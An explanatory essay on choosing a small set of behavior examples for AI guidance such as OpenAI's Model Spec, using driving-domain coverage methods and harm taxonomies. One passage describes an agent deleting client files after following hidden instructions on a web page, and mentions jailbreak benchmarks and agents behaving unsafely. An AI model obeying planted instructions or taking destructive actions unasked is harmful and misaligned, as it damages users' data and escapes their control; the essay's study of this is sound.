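# Covering situations with few cases: taxonomies and combinatorial methods for choosing AI behavior examples

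## What behavior examples are and what it means for them to cover situations

Companies that build AI models publish *behavior guidance*, documents that set out how those models should act. The two best known are the Model Spec of OpenAI, whose models run ChatGPT, and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They consist mostly of principles, rules and explanations. A *behavior example* is more concrete. It consists of one situation put to a model, usually a short conversation, together with the response the authors want or a verdict on several possible responses. A document has room for a limited number of examples, but people bring the models an unlimited variety of requests, so the authors have to choose a few examples that together cover a great many situations.

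OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and the current one on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the values behind the new version: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. Anthropic's constitution dates from January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, present it as a detailed description of the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

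Anthropic replaced its May 2023 constitution partly because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a similar reason for the company's October rewrite, saying that models need good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address the situation. Neither company switched to principles alone. Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on help with biological weapons. OpenAI kept rules, defaults and worked examples.

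OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had defended that choice a few months earlier. It argues that intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics, but that "helpful and safe" is different because people disagree about the trade-offs, and intelligence alone does not determine which one a model should make. The company compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings and clarifications because it cannot anticipate every case, and the Spec's examples are the closest thing it has to such rulings.

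### What the examples do

An example in the Spec is a short prompt with, usually, one response that complies and one that does not. OpenAI often picks a hard prompt near an important decision boundary. In one, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response starts on the plan, while the violating response first makes the user deal with ethical questions. OpenAI tries to keep out complexity that would obscure the conflict, rather than simulate a realistic conversation. It also uses the examples to convey tone, which is hard to describe in rules. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a newer example about privacy, in which a user mentions a pregnancy in one conversation and later, in another, asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should leave the pregnancy out of the message.

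OpenAI wrote the Spec primarily for people: its own staff, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Examples make it easier for these readers to disagree with it. Someone who thinks the tobacco entrepreneur deserves a lecture can object to that example more easily than to a sentence about respecting intellectual freedom.

The link to training is closer at Anthropic. Azar reports that the company uses its constitution directly to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that even a document that never enters training can influence a model indirectly, because it records an intention that guides what the company decides to train. Neither route guarantees much about how a model will behave in a particular new case. OpenAI concedes that training can never cover all possible behaviors, and that a model may produce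 the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong elsewhere.

When an example already establishes how a model should answer a prompt, testers can check the model's answer against it and judge similar prompts by comparison. OpenAI wants the rules to be definite enough that one reader can answer a realistic prompt and another can tell whether that answer follows them. It leaves most unusual requests to broader test sets.

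New examples tend to come with new policy. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention added examples of how to answer users in distress. A new section on people's ties to the real world came with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI says Spec updates usually result from public feedback, problems noticed internally, changes of policy, and new products or capabilities. This is a sensible way to maintain a document, but it puts examples on topics that have recently drawn attention and gives no particular reason to expect any on topics nobody has complained about yet.

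### Cases, dimensions, levels and cells

Finding such a region requires a way to describe situations. For example, a hotel might have an AI model answer messages to its front desk. Near midnight, a man writes that his wife is in room 412, that she has stopped answering her phone, and that he needs a key. He is frantic, and he is not on the booking. This is a *case*, one concrete situation put to a model. The case becomes a *behavior example* when it is paired with what the hotel wants the model to do, which is to get a member of staff up to the room at once and issue no key.

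Other messages will differ from this one in who is writing (a guest, a relative of a guest, or a stranger) and in whether the writer is calm or distressed. Each of these differences is a *dimension*, and each possible value of a dimension is a *level*. A *cell* is a combination of one level from every dimension. Three kinds of writer and two states of mind give six cells, and the frantic husband's message belongs in the cell "relative, distressed".

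Thousands of different cases would fit in that cell, and they do not all have the same right answer. For example, if the wife had told the desk that morning to keep her husband away, the model should not even confirm that she is staying there, but neither dimension records her request.

A *taxonomy* is an ordered list of categories for sorting harms, requests or situations. The hotel might sort its messages by subject: keys, the whereabouts of guests, charges and emergencies. The husband's message is about a key and possibly also an emergency, so the hotel needs a rule for which category to use.

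### Three things a set can cover

"Good coverage" can mean that every clause of the guidance has an example, or that every kind of situation has one, which in the simplest version means every cell. It can also mean the share of traffic, the messages people really send, that resembles at least one example by some stated test. All three have more detailed formulas. The hotel example shows how much they can differ.

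Suppose the assistant's guidance has four clauses: give keys only to people on the booking; never confirm who is staying; refund charges according to the posted policy; pass emergencies to a human at once. In one month it gets 1,000 messages. Of these, 900 come from calm guests disputing a charge. Another 60 are about keys, 40 from calm guests and 20 from everyone else. The last 40 are questions about a guest or reports of an emergency, none from calm guests. A message resembles an example if both fall under the same clause and in the same cell.

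| Set of examples | Clauses | Cells | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples, one per clause, every writer a calm guest | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 94% |
| Six examples about keys, one per cell | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6% |
| One example: a calm guest disputes a charge | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 90% |

The four-example set looks excellent when measured by clauses and traffic, but it has no example for the husband at midnight, and the 6% of messages it misses include every emergency. The six examples about keys don't cover refunds, which make up most of the hotel's mail. A single example covers 90% of traffic because the traffic is so lopsided.

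The score for cells also depends on which dimensions someone chooses. If the hotel adds time of day as a dimension, with the levels day and night, there are twelve cells, and the examples about keys drop from full coverage to half even though they haven't changed.

An example can also count toward coverage but teach very little. Mowshowitz's (2026) main new criticism of the October rewrite, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers. Several considerations point the same way, so a reader learns nothing about which should take priority when they conflict. If he is right, those examples fall short of OpenAI's aim of working near decision boundaries, and counting the clauses that have examples would not reveal this problem.

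### Model Spec Evals, a test set built clause by clause

OpenAI has built a test set for the Spec based on the first of these ideas, coverage of clauses. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how the company picked 225 "focus areas", each an important clause, from every policy section of the Spec and wrote 596 prompts to test them, about 2.6 per clause. These are test prompts, not examples in guidance, so what they show about coverage only partly applies to a guidance document.

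Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric, a brief note of what compliance means in that case. In one, a developer (a business building a product on OpenAI's model) sets up a "HaikuBot" that must answer every message with a single haiku and nothing else. A user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, so only a single haiku complies under the rubric.

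Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics. At least one researcher then read every prompt to check that it was realistic and meaningfully tested its clause. To check the rubrics, the team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label each one compliant or not, and compared those labels with the verdicts reached using the rubric. When the two differed, someone worked out whether the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label was wrong.

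The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7. It scores each response five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe expect that some of the increase arose because the Spec changed after OpenAI had trained the older models, but they also see real improvement.

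Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the collection is small relative to the Spec's scope and gives a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view". It leaves out images and agentic settings, in which a model takes actions with tools. Its users are everyday people with simple requests, and none of them try to trick the model. The scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often a situation comes up in real use, so Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously and prefer comparing models within a section of the Spec.

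If the 596 prompts were random draws, an overall score of 87% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the gap between 72% and 89% is far more than noise. Resolution is low for a single clause, which has only two or three prompts. A model that broke a clause 30% of the time would still pass all three of its prompts about a third of the time. A clause can also count as covered when its few prompts miss most of the situations it governs. The rule on conflicting instructions, for example, applies to a bank's assistant and a homework tutor as much as to HaikuBot.

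Chan worries that tests can miss how people use a model, for instance in extremely long chats, and that some behaviors in a spec have no clearly matching test. His example is OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, which discusses destructive actions on data but has no clear test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

Coverage of clauses also goes out of date when someone edits the document. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the October rewrite added a subsection on considering context carefully and new defaults on human agency and social norms. A test set from March could not have included prompts written for those clauses, and Guo and Wolfe said they would keep changing theirs as the Spec changed. A list of the kinds of situation is less affected by such edits, because a frantic husband at the front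 desk is the same situation under the old and new rules.

### Tens, hundreds and hundreds of thousands

OpenAI doesn't say how many examples are in the Spec, only that it keeps the number "relatively small" and picks the most informative ones. Tens of examples is a reasonable order of magnitude for a document that people will read. Test sets like Model Spec Evals contain hundreds of prompts, and researchers have used models to write hundreds of thousands of scenarios that set one value against another. Much of the evidence about coverage comes from these larger sets, and there are several reasons to be careful about applying it to a set of tens of examples.

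The first is that the items serve different purposes. A test prompt measures a model, and a second prompt on the same clause makes the measurement more precise. An example in guidance has to help a reader or a model with cases it does not mention. A second example on the same clause may be wasted space, or it may show where the boundary is. A test with no prompt for a clause can't show how the model handles that clause. When guidance has no example for a clause, the model may still handle it well because the principle was clear enough.

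The items are also selected differently. OpenAI limits the Spec's examples to one hard conflict each, whereas its researchers checked the test prompts for realism and kept to simple, everyday requests. An item that suits one purpose could easily be unsuitable for the other. Researchers can read 596 prompts one at a time but could hardly do so for 300,000, so much of the repetition and error from generating a pool that large is likely to remain.

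A document with 50 examples and 225 important clauses leaves at least 175 clauses without an example of their own, unless some examples cover more than one clause. Covering every clause is realistic for a test set but probably not for a document. A small set also has to be planned if it is to fill every cell. A pool of 300,000 varied scenarios would almost certainly fill all six of the hotel's cells by chance, but six examples drawn at random, with every cell equally likely, would fill all six only about once in 65 tries.

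## Stating which situations the examples are for

The hotel's six cells made sense because everyone could see that they divided up the messages to one front desk. Guidance for a general assistant has no such natural boundary, so nobody can say what share of situations a set of examples covers until someone writes down which situations the examples are for.

Engineers of automated vehicles met this problem early, because a car that drives itself well on a dry motorway may be dangerous on an icy side street. They address it by writing down the conditions in which a system should work, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). AI developers outside driving have been slow to adopt ODDs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes them for AI systems in general, and argues that without one, the people who design or deploy a system cannot tell what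 conditions will make it stop behaving as intended.

### What an automated car's domain contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. For example, a vehicle might be designed to drive only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions must hold at once, so after dark the vehicle is outside its ODD even if it is on the base and driving under 25 mph.

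SAE International sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 3 feature does all the driving but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 feature can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Both monitor their own limits and will not engage outside them. Level 5 has no operational design domain (ODD) limits, but a Level 5 car may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm, because it is only expected to handle conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

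A brief lapse in the conditions does not always count as leaving the domain. SAE International describes a highway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature keeps working when the lines fade for a short stretch, using a digital map or the car ahead, but if they stay hidden for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

ISO's standard 34503 on how to write an ODD (ISO, 2023) distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions the vehicle will meet where its owner deploys it. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will list everything that occurs there, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that nobody has identified.

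### Scenery, environment and moving things

ISO's taxonomy has three top-level categories, and so does the British specification that fed into it, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883. *Scenery* is whatever cannot move, such as lanes, junctions and tunnels. *Environmental conditions* include weather, light and radio connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself. BSI turned the specification into a guide to applying the ISO standard in *PAS 1883* (2025), but the 2020 text shows clearly what a single entry looks like.

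For rainfall, BSI requires a rate in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area of measurement, since rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. It suggests five bands: light (under 2.5 mm/h), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100) and cloudburst (over 100). A developer then states a limit. The Capri project, which tested automated vehicles off the road in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, allowed rain up to 10 mm/h. That limit includes the lightest part of the heavy band, so neither "heavy rain allowed" nor "no heavy rain" would have described it correctly. Ready-made levels borrowed for AI examples can also fail to match the limit a developer needs to describe.

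Conditions also depend on one another. One of BSI's sample domains allows motorways except when it rains, and BSI points out that this is hard to express in a checklist but can be expressed in prose. However, prose can leave out limits. Capri's checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but the prose version of the same domain allows them without mentioning depth.

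*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the automotive standards association ASAM. Anything the author does not mention is outside the domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. An author can choose a mode for the whole document or separately for each attribute.

### Layers of a scene and levels of detail

Engineers also need an orderly way to describe the scenes that occur within an ODD's limits. PEGASUS, a German research project on highway automation, used a six-layer model. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) refined it and extended it to cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They compare the model to a board game in which the lowest three layers are the board, the fourth holds the pieces and their moves, and the last two hover above and influence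 everything else. The hotel column below is an analogy and is not part of the published model.

| Layer | On the road | At the hotel's front desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | The hotel's standing instructions to the model |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, street lamps | The app in which the chat appears |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadwork signs, a fallen tree | A notice that the lift is out tonight |
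| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | The husband and his messages |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, wind, lighting | Language, time of night |
| 6. Digital information | State of the traffic lights, radio messages | Booking records the model looks up |

Layers let an engineer change one part of a scene and keep the rest the same. Someone writing examples can likewise keep the husband's message word for word and change only the booking record, so that readers see which fact changed the answer. Deciding which layer something belongs to takes some care. For example, Scholtes and colleagues put a falling tree in Layer 4 and the same tree lying across the street in Layer 3.

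The level of detail is a separate choice. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes one scene at three levels. The *functional* scenario states in a fixed vocabulary that a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. The *logical* scenario replaces the words with ranges for lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, plus the condition that the truck is ahead of the car. It can also record how often each value occurs in reality. The *concrete* scenario fixes one number from each range. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used this scheme to specify logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system, based on a UN regulation.

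For the hotel, a functional scenario might be "a relative who is not on the booking asks for a key at night". The logical version would give the hour (22:00 to 06:00), the relation (spouse, parent, adult child), the number of earlier messages (0 to 10) and whether any staff are on duty. The concrete version is the husband at 23:50, in his third message, with one porter downstairs. The logical version is the weakest of the three here because Menzel and colleagues want every word in the vocabulary to correspond to parameters, and "frantic" has no parameter comparable to the radius of a curve.

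A concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behavior, just as a case becomes a behavior example when someone adds the right response. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, also requires a note of the acceptable variations. Guidance authors could usefully do the same, because a single compliant response doesn't show readers how much another answer could differ and still be right.

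### Measuring how well scenarios cover a domain

One logical scenario contains an unlimited number of concrete ones, so the share of concrete scenarios in a database is always close to zero. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, count at a coarser level. They sort recorded scenarios into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and attach tags taken from the ODD, such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lane to the left". Their tag-based metric is

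$$\text{Coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{c\in C}\min\bigl(n,\;N(l,c)\bigr)$$

Here *L* is the set of tags, *C* is the set of categories, and *N(l, c)* is the number of scenarios in category *c* that carry tag *l*. The target *n* is the chosen number of scenarios for each tag-category pair. Scenarios beyond the first *n* for a pair do not count, so a surplus in one pair cannot make up for a shortage in another.

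The team tried this on drone recordings of German motorways, treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one. With 18 tags and 10 categories, there are 180 pairs. Coverage was 100% at *n* = 10 and fell for larger values. The rarest pair, in which the automated vehicle changes lane with another behind it while a nearby vehicle moves to the right, occurs only 12 times. Calculated from the published counts, coverage at *n* = 100 is about 97%. That average doesn't show that the whole shortfall comes from nine pairs, eight of them lane changes by the automated vehicle.

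Another of their metrics is the share of all recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either there was no other vehicle or no other vehicle was doing anything on the list of ten categories. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would bring the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that such gains can be easy to achieve, since the two categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would cover every moment but could still miss important details. In the same way, the category "user asks for help" would cover a whole set of AI examples but could miss important differences between them.

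Their tag-based formula applies directly to the hotel. Its four subjects (keys, whereabouts, charges, emergencies) can serve as categories and its five levels (guest, relative, stranger, calm, distressed) as tags, which makes 20 pairs. With *n* = 1, the set of four calm guests scores 40% and the six examples about keys score 25%. Twelve examples, with a calm guest, a calm relative and a distressed stranger for each subject, are enough for 100%. But the metric pairs tags only with categories, not with each other, so this set scores 100% without including a distressed relative such as the husband at midnight.

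It also takes the ODD as given. The recordings contain only motorways, so a full score on them is not evidence about city streets. De Gelder and colleagues leave to future research how to measure whether an ODD covers the conditions a vehicle actually meets.

### Writing a domain statement for an assistant

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that assistants range from specialists to generalists, and even a specialist may draw on general abilities. The hotel's front-desk assistant can probably also write poems and discuss medical symptoms. SAE International says that a car's limits generally reflect what its technology can do, but the hotel assistant's limits mostly reflect what the hotel wants, so someone has to write them down.

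| Attribute | The hotel's statement | How the hotel can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Text messages to one front desk, day and night | Known in advance |
| Users | Guests, their relatives, strangers | Booking record, if the writer gives a true name |
| Languages | English and Spanish | From the text |
| Tools | Look up bookings, issue keys, refund charges, page staff | The hotel grants each one |
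| Length | Up to 40 messages | By counting |
| Subjects | Keys, whereabouts, charges, emergencies | Somebody, or some model, has to judge |
| On leaving the domain | Say so and page staff | From the logs |

Tools belong in restrictive mode, because the model should have only the powers that are listed. Users have to be in permissive mode, since anyone can write to the desk.

Length is one of the easier attributes to specify. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) mentions an experiment in which a language model works out whether a coin shows heads or tails after a described series of flips. Series with more flips than the specification allows count as out of domain, which is as clear a limit as 10 mm/h of rain. The paper also gives a request for a cake recipe in a chat for fixing internet connections as an example of a clearly out-of-domain input, but adds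 that specifying the domain is often not trivial.

The last row of the table needs the most thought. Guidance from the University of York on automated vehicles requires developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If a guest in the middle of a refund asks which of his pills he can take together, the question falls outside the model's conditions, and the model should say it cannot advise on that and offer to fetch someone. If he only mentioned his medicine in passing, the model could continue with the refund, as a vehicle can continue through a short stretch of faded lane lines. Offering to fetch someone works only if someone is available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an ODD for ships that includes the human operators' capabilities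 and the fallbacks. A hotel with nobody on duty at 3 a.m. needs a different last row for those hours, such as the number of an all-night pharmacy.

### A published scope statement

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, stated which situations its safety benchmark covers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) limits the benchmark to an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, in the cultural setting of Western Europe and North America. It explains that the same model can have different safety requirements depending on how, where and for whom it is deployed. A good result therefore does not necessarily apply to therapy, financial advice, education or customer service.

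They also name three kinds of user: a typical adult with no harmful aim, an adult at risk of suicide or self-harm, and someone who wants to do harm but knows little about how and does not use tricks to get around a model's safeguards. They left skilled attackers, bystanders and relatives of victims for later versions. The systems take in and return text, with no added filters, and the scope section sets no limit on conversation length. The list of hazards is a separate part of the design.

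This is good practice for a test set and, according to Vidgen and colleagues, more explicit than most earlier benchmarks. Test makers can leave out children and report that they did, and the scores will still be informative about adult users. But children will use a public assistant whatever the company's guidance says. In ISO's terms, test makers can narrow the target domain to fit the ODD, but guidance for a public assistant has to address the whole target domain.

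### Where conversations differ from roads

Driving, like conversation, can involve an unlimited number of situations. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that a vehicle's operational domain can be infinite and can change over time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise calls it impossible to enumerate every driving situation, and recommends richer structures than category trees for complex domains. The more serious differences between driving and conversation are in what a system can observe and what it can decline.

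The front desk has no way to tell whether the man is a worried husband or someone his wife is hiding from, and Vidgen and colleagues concede that prompts alone do not always reveal a user's true intent. In driving, instruments can measure rain, but BSI found snowfall rates hard to define in a meaningful way, so it grades snow by how far a person can see through it. People writing examples can likewise define levels by what appears in the conversation, using "the writer says he is the husband" instead of "the writer is the husband". The honest man and the dangerous man then fall in the same cell, so the example needs a response that is acceptable for both, such as sending staff to the room without issuing a key.

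An automated driving system can refuse to turn on outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. A chat assistant cannot avoid situations this way, because the chat has already begun when the first message arrives, the user can raise any subject, and refusing can itself be the wrong behavior. Its actions can still be restricted. The hotel can block its assistant from issuing a key when the name does not match the booking, much as a car blocks its highway feature in town, but it cannot block a conversation about keys. A general assistant is closest to Level 5, full driving automation, for which ISO requires no ODD. SAE International can still use a skilled human driver as the benchmark for Level 5, but no single profession could be the benchmark for an assistant that gets questions about tax, grief and Python.

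The six-layer model also deliberately leaves out goals, values and norms, because Scholtes and colleagues want an objective description of what is physically observable. Guidance needs norms, but it is still worth separating them from the description of the case in each example. If the case begins "a manipulative user asks for a key", the author has already judged the request. With a neutral case, the judgment and the reasons for it appear in the response, where readers can inspect them. The hotel's instructions still belong in the case because they are text the model can see, just as traffic signs belong in Layer 1.

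ISO's advice on testing needs the least change to apply to a chat assistant. It calls for scenarios inside the domain, at its boundary and outside it, partly to make sure that nobody misuses the system in situations it was not built for. The examples therefore have to cover more situations than the service is meant to handle. The hotel will never offer medical advice, but its examples need to include a guest asking for some.

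## Sorting harms and requests into categories

A general assistant needs a much longer list of subjects than the hotel's keys, whereabouts, charges and emergencies. Most published lists come from makers of safety tests, and most sort *hazards*, which Vidgen and colleagues define as sources or situations with a potential for harm. People writing guidance can borrow these lists, but a list that organizes thousands of test prompts may be too detailed for a few dozen examples and may have no category for harmless requests.

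### How MLCommons made its first list

Defining the 13 hazards in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark took ten weeks. A small group wrote most of the drafts and brought them to weekly meetings of the wider working group. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, 50 evaluation datasets and 50 research and policy papers, along with the community guidelines of at least ten industry safety teams. They then refined the definitions by writing and reviewing prompts. Guidance authors can repeat that last step with little effort by writing new cases and revising the definitions when nobody can decide where a case belongs.

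A hazard got priority if the harm is internationally recognized as illegal, or if it poses a heightened risk to society or to individuals. Version 0.5 has tests for seven of the 13 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It does not yet have tests for the other six: specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation, and sexual content.

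Many harms fit more than one of these categories, so Vidgen and colleagues wrote rules for the overlaps. Violence against oneself counts as suicide and self-harm. A sexual crime counts as sex-related even if it is violent, unless the victim is under 18, in which case it counts as child sexual exploitation. Encouraging someone to make an indiscriminate weapon belongs under weapons, but encouraging someone to use one belongs under violent crimes.

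The hotel could classify the midnight message about room 412 in the same way. If its rule is that any message suggesting danger to a person is an emergency, whatever else the writer wants, then the husband's request for a key is an emergency.

### The twelve hazards of AILuminate

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 of the benchmark, which sorts 12 hazards into three groups. There are 12 because advice about elections is now part of specialized advice.

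| Group | Hazards | What unites them |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons | A response could lead to bodily harm |
| Nonphysical | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy | Bodily harm is unlikely, but people or society may suffer in other ways |
| Contextual | Specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal); sexual content | Harmful in some products and harmless in others |

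A company can switch off a contextual hazard that does not apply to its product. For example, sexual content may be a feature of one service but unacceptable in another that children use.

The category definitions are more useful to a guidance author than the names because each one describes both acceptable and unacceptable responses. For example, a response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Hate covers only sensitive personal characteristics, so demeaning people for their profession or politics doesn't count. A behavior example also needs a judgment about whether the response is acceptable, and a label such as "hate" doesn't provide one.

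Later versions of AILuminate have changed its languages more than its list of hazards. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives the same number of hazards for that version. By October 2026 the assessment standard had reached version 1.4, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) still describes twelve categories. Each test item is one prompt and one response, so MLCommons excludes hazards such as bias that need a longer context or repeated interactions.

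### By subject or by cause

MLCommons sorts harms mainly by subject, which a reader can usually identify from the text. Sorting by how the harm comes about takes more information, but it is often more useful for deciding what the model should do.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks for agents using ten risk categories, several of which describe causes. It classifies harms involving tools by root cause rather than surface behavior. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of client files. Sorted by subject, this is loss of data whatever the cause. In the paper's scheme, it is direct misuse if the user requested the deletion to sabotage a colleague, indirect prompt injection if the agent followed hidden instructions on a web page, tool misuse if the agent passed the wrong folder name to a tool, and a memory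 risk if the software shortened a long conversation and dropped the user's instruction to confirm before deleting anything.

The right behavior also differs. The agent should refuse the saboteur, ignore the web page, and check the folder name before deleting. The fourth case is harder because the agent no longer has the instruction it is violating. The example's writer knows the cause, but the model may have no way to detect it. If it can't, the useful guidance is to make a general habit of asking before deleting.

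People seem able to identify the source of a risk about as reliably as the resulting harm. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 records of agents behaving unsafely. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, the same for the real-world harm, and 67.3% for the failure mode, meaning how the agent went wrong. Fifty records is a small sample, but the gap suggests that guidance authors should be wary of categories that depend on diagnosing an agent's mistake.

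Subject and cause can also be two separate dimensions. Maple and colleagues separate the hazard from the technique for getting around a model's safeguards, because any technique can be combined with any hazard. If a single list includes both "weapons" and "hidden instructions", a web page with hidden instructions to help with a weapon fits both categories, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

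### One label or several

Vidgen and colleagues wanted each prompt in version 0.5 to meet the criteria of only one hazard, so that no prompt counted twice and a bad score pointed to one problem. They acknowledge that some prompts, such as violent hate speech, still fit two categories. The rule also excluded some realistic cases. Much of the concern about indiscriminate weapons involves terrorism, but their weapons prompts leave terrorism out. They said they were considering tags for later versions so that one prompt could belong to several categories.

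Version 1.0 partly relaxes the rule. A prompt can still have one assigned hazard, but a response to it may be unacceptable under another hazard or several. Human annotators only have to decide whether the response is unacceptable under any hazard, not which one.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) deals with overlap on a larger scale, because the datasets it compares use at least ten labeling schemes that do not match. Some have a single label for offensive text, and one type has a hierarchy of twelve hazards. The paper maps them all to six categories according to each label's definition, never its name alone. It puts a label that spans two categories under both, with a note, and records a label that fits none as outside the framework. The same rules would suit anyone combining several companies' policies into one list for guidance.

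Examples that fit more than one category are especially valuable in guidance. If the hotel files the husband's message only under emergencies, readers may miss that the rule about keys still applies. If the message has both tags, readers can see that sending staff up without issuing a key satisfies both rules. Mowshowitz complained that many of OpenAI's new examples had overdetermined answers, and a case with two tags is more likely to contain considerations that favor different answers.

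However, tags can inflate a coverage score. An example with six tags would count as covering six categories, even if four of them were barely relevant. Giving each example one main category and any number of tags avoids this, as long as every category is the main one in at least one example.

### How many categories

Published taxonomies differ widely in how finely they divide harms. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses 44 categories of potentially unsafe request. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 314, which it groups into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

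| Source | Categories | Prompts per category | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | 13, of which 7 have tests | About 6,200 on average, from templates | Existing taxonomies, datasets, policies and interviews |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 12 | 2,000, half of them for practice | Version 0.5 and feedback on it |
| Xie and colleagues | 44 | 10 | Ten earlier safety datasets |
| Zeng and colleagues | 314 | About 18 on average | 8 government regulations and 16 company policies |

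Xie and colleagues argue for fine categories because the meaning of broad ones such as "illegal activities" changes with place and time. Hate speech can be a crime in Germany, but the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. Fine categories also let a company ignore only the topics it considers acceptable, such as legal advice. Broad categories can also hide imbalances like the one in the ten datasets they examined, which had about a third as many self-harm prompts as fraud prompts.

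Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models and found differences in refusal rates that an average for each broad category would have hidden. The models refused most requests for hate speech about age, but many refused far less often when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. Within the category for suicide and self-injury, the models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

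These results come from test prompts. In guidance, separate examples for age and genetic information add little if the right response is the same for both, unless models keep getting one of them wrong. Covering such fine categories would also take too many examples. With one category per example, fifty examples would cover all 44 of Xie and colleagues' categories but leave 264 of the larger taxonomy's 314 without an example.

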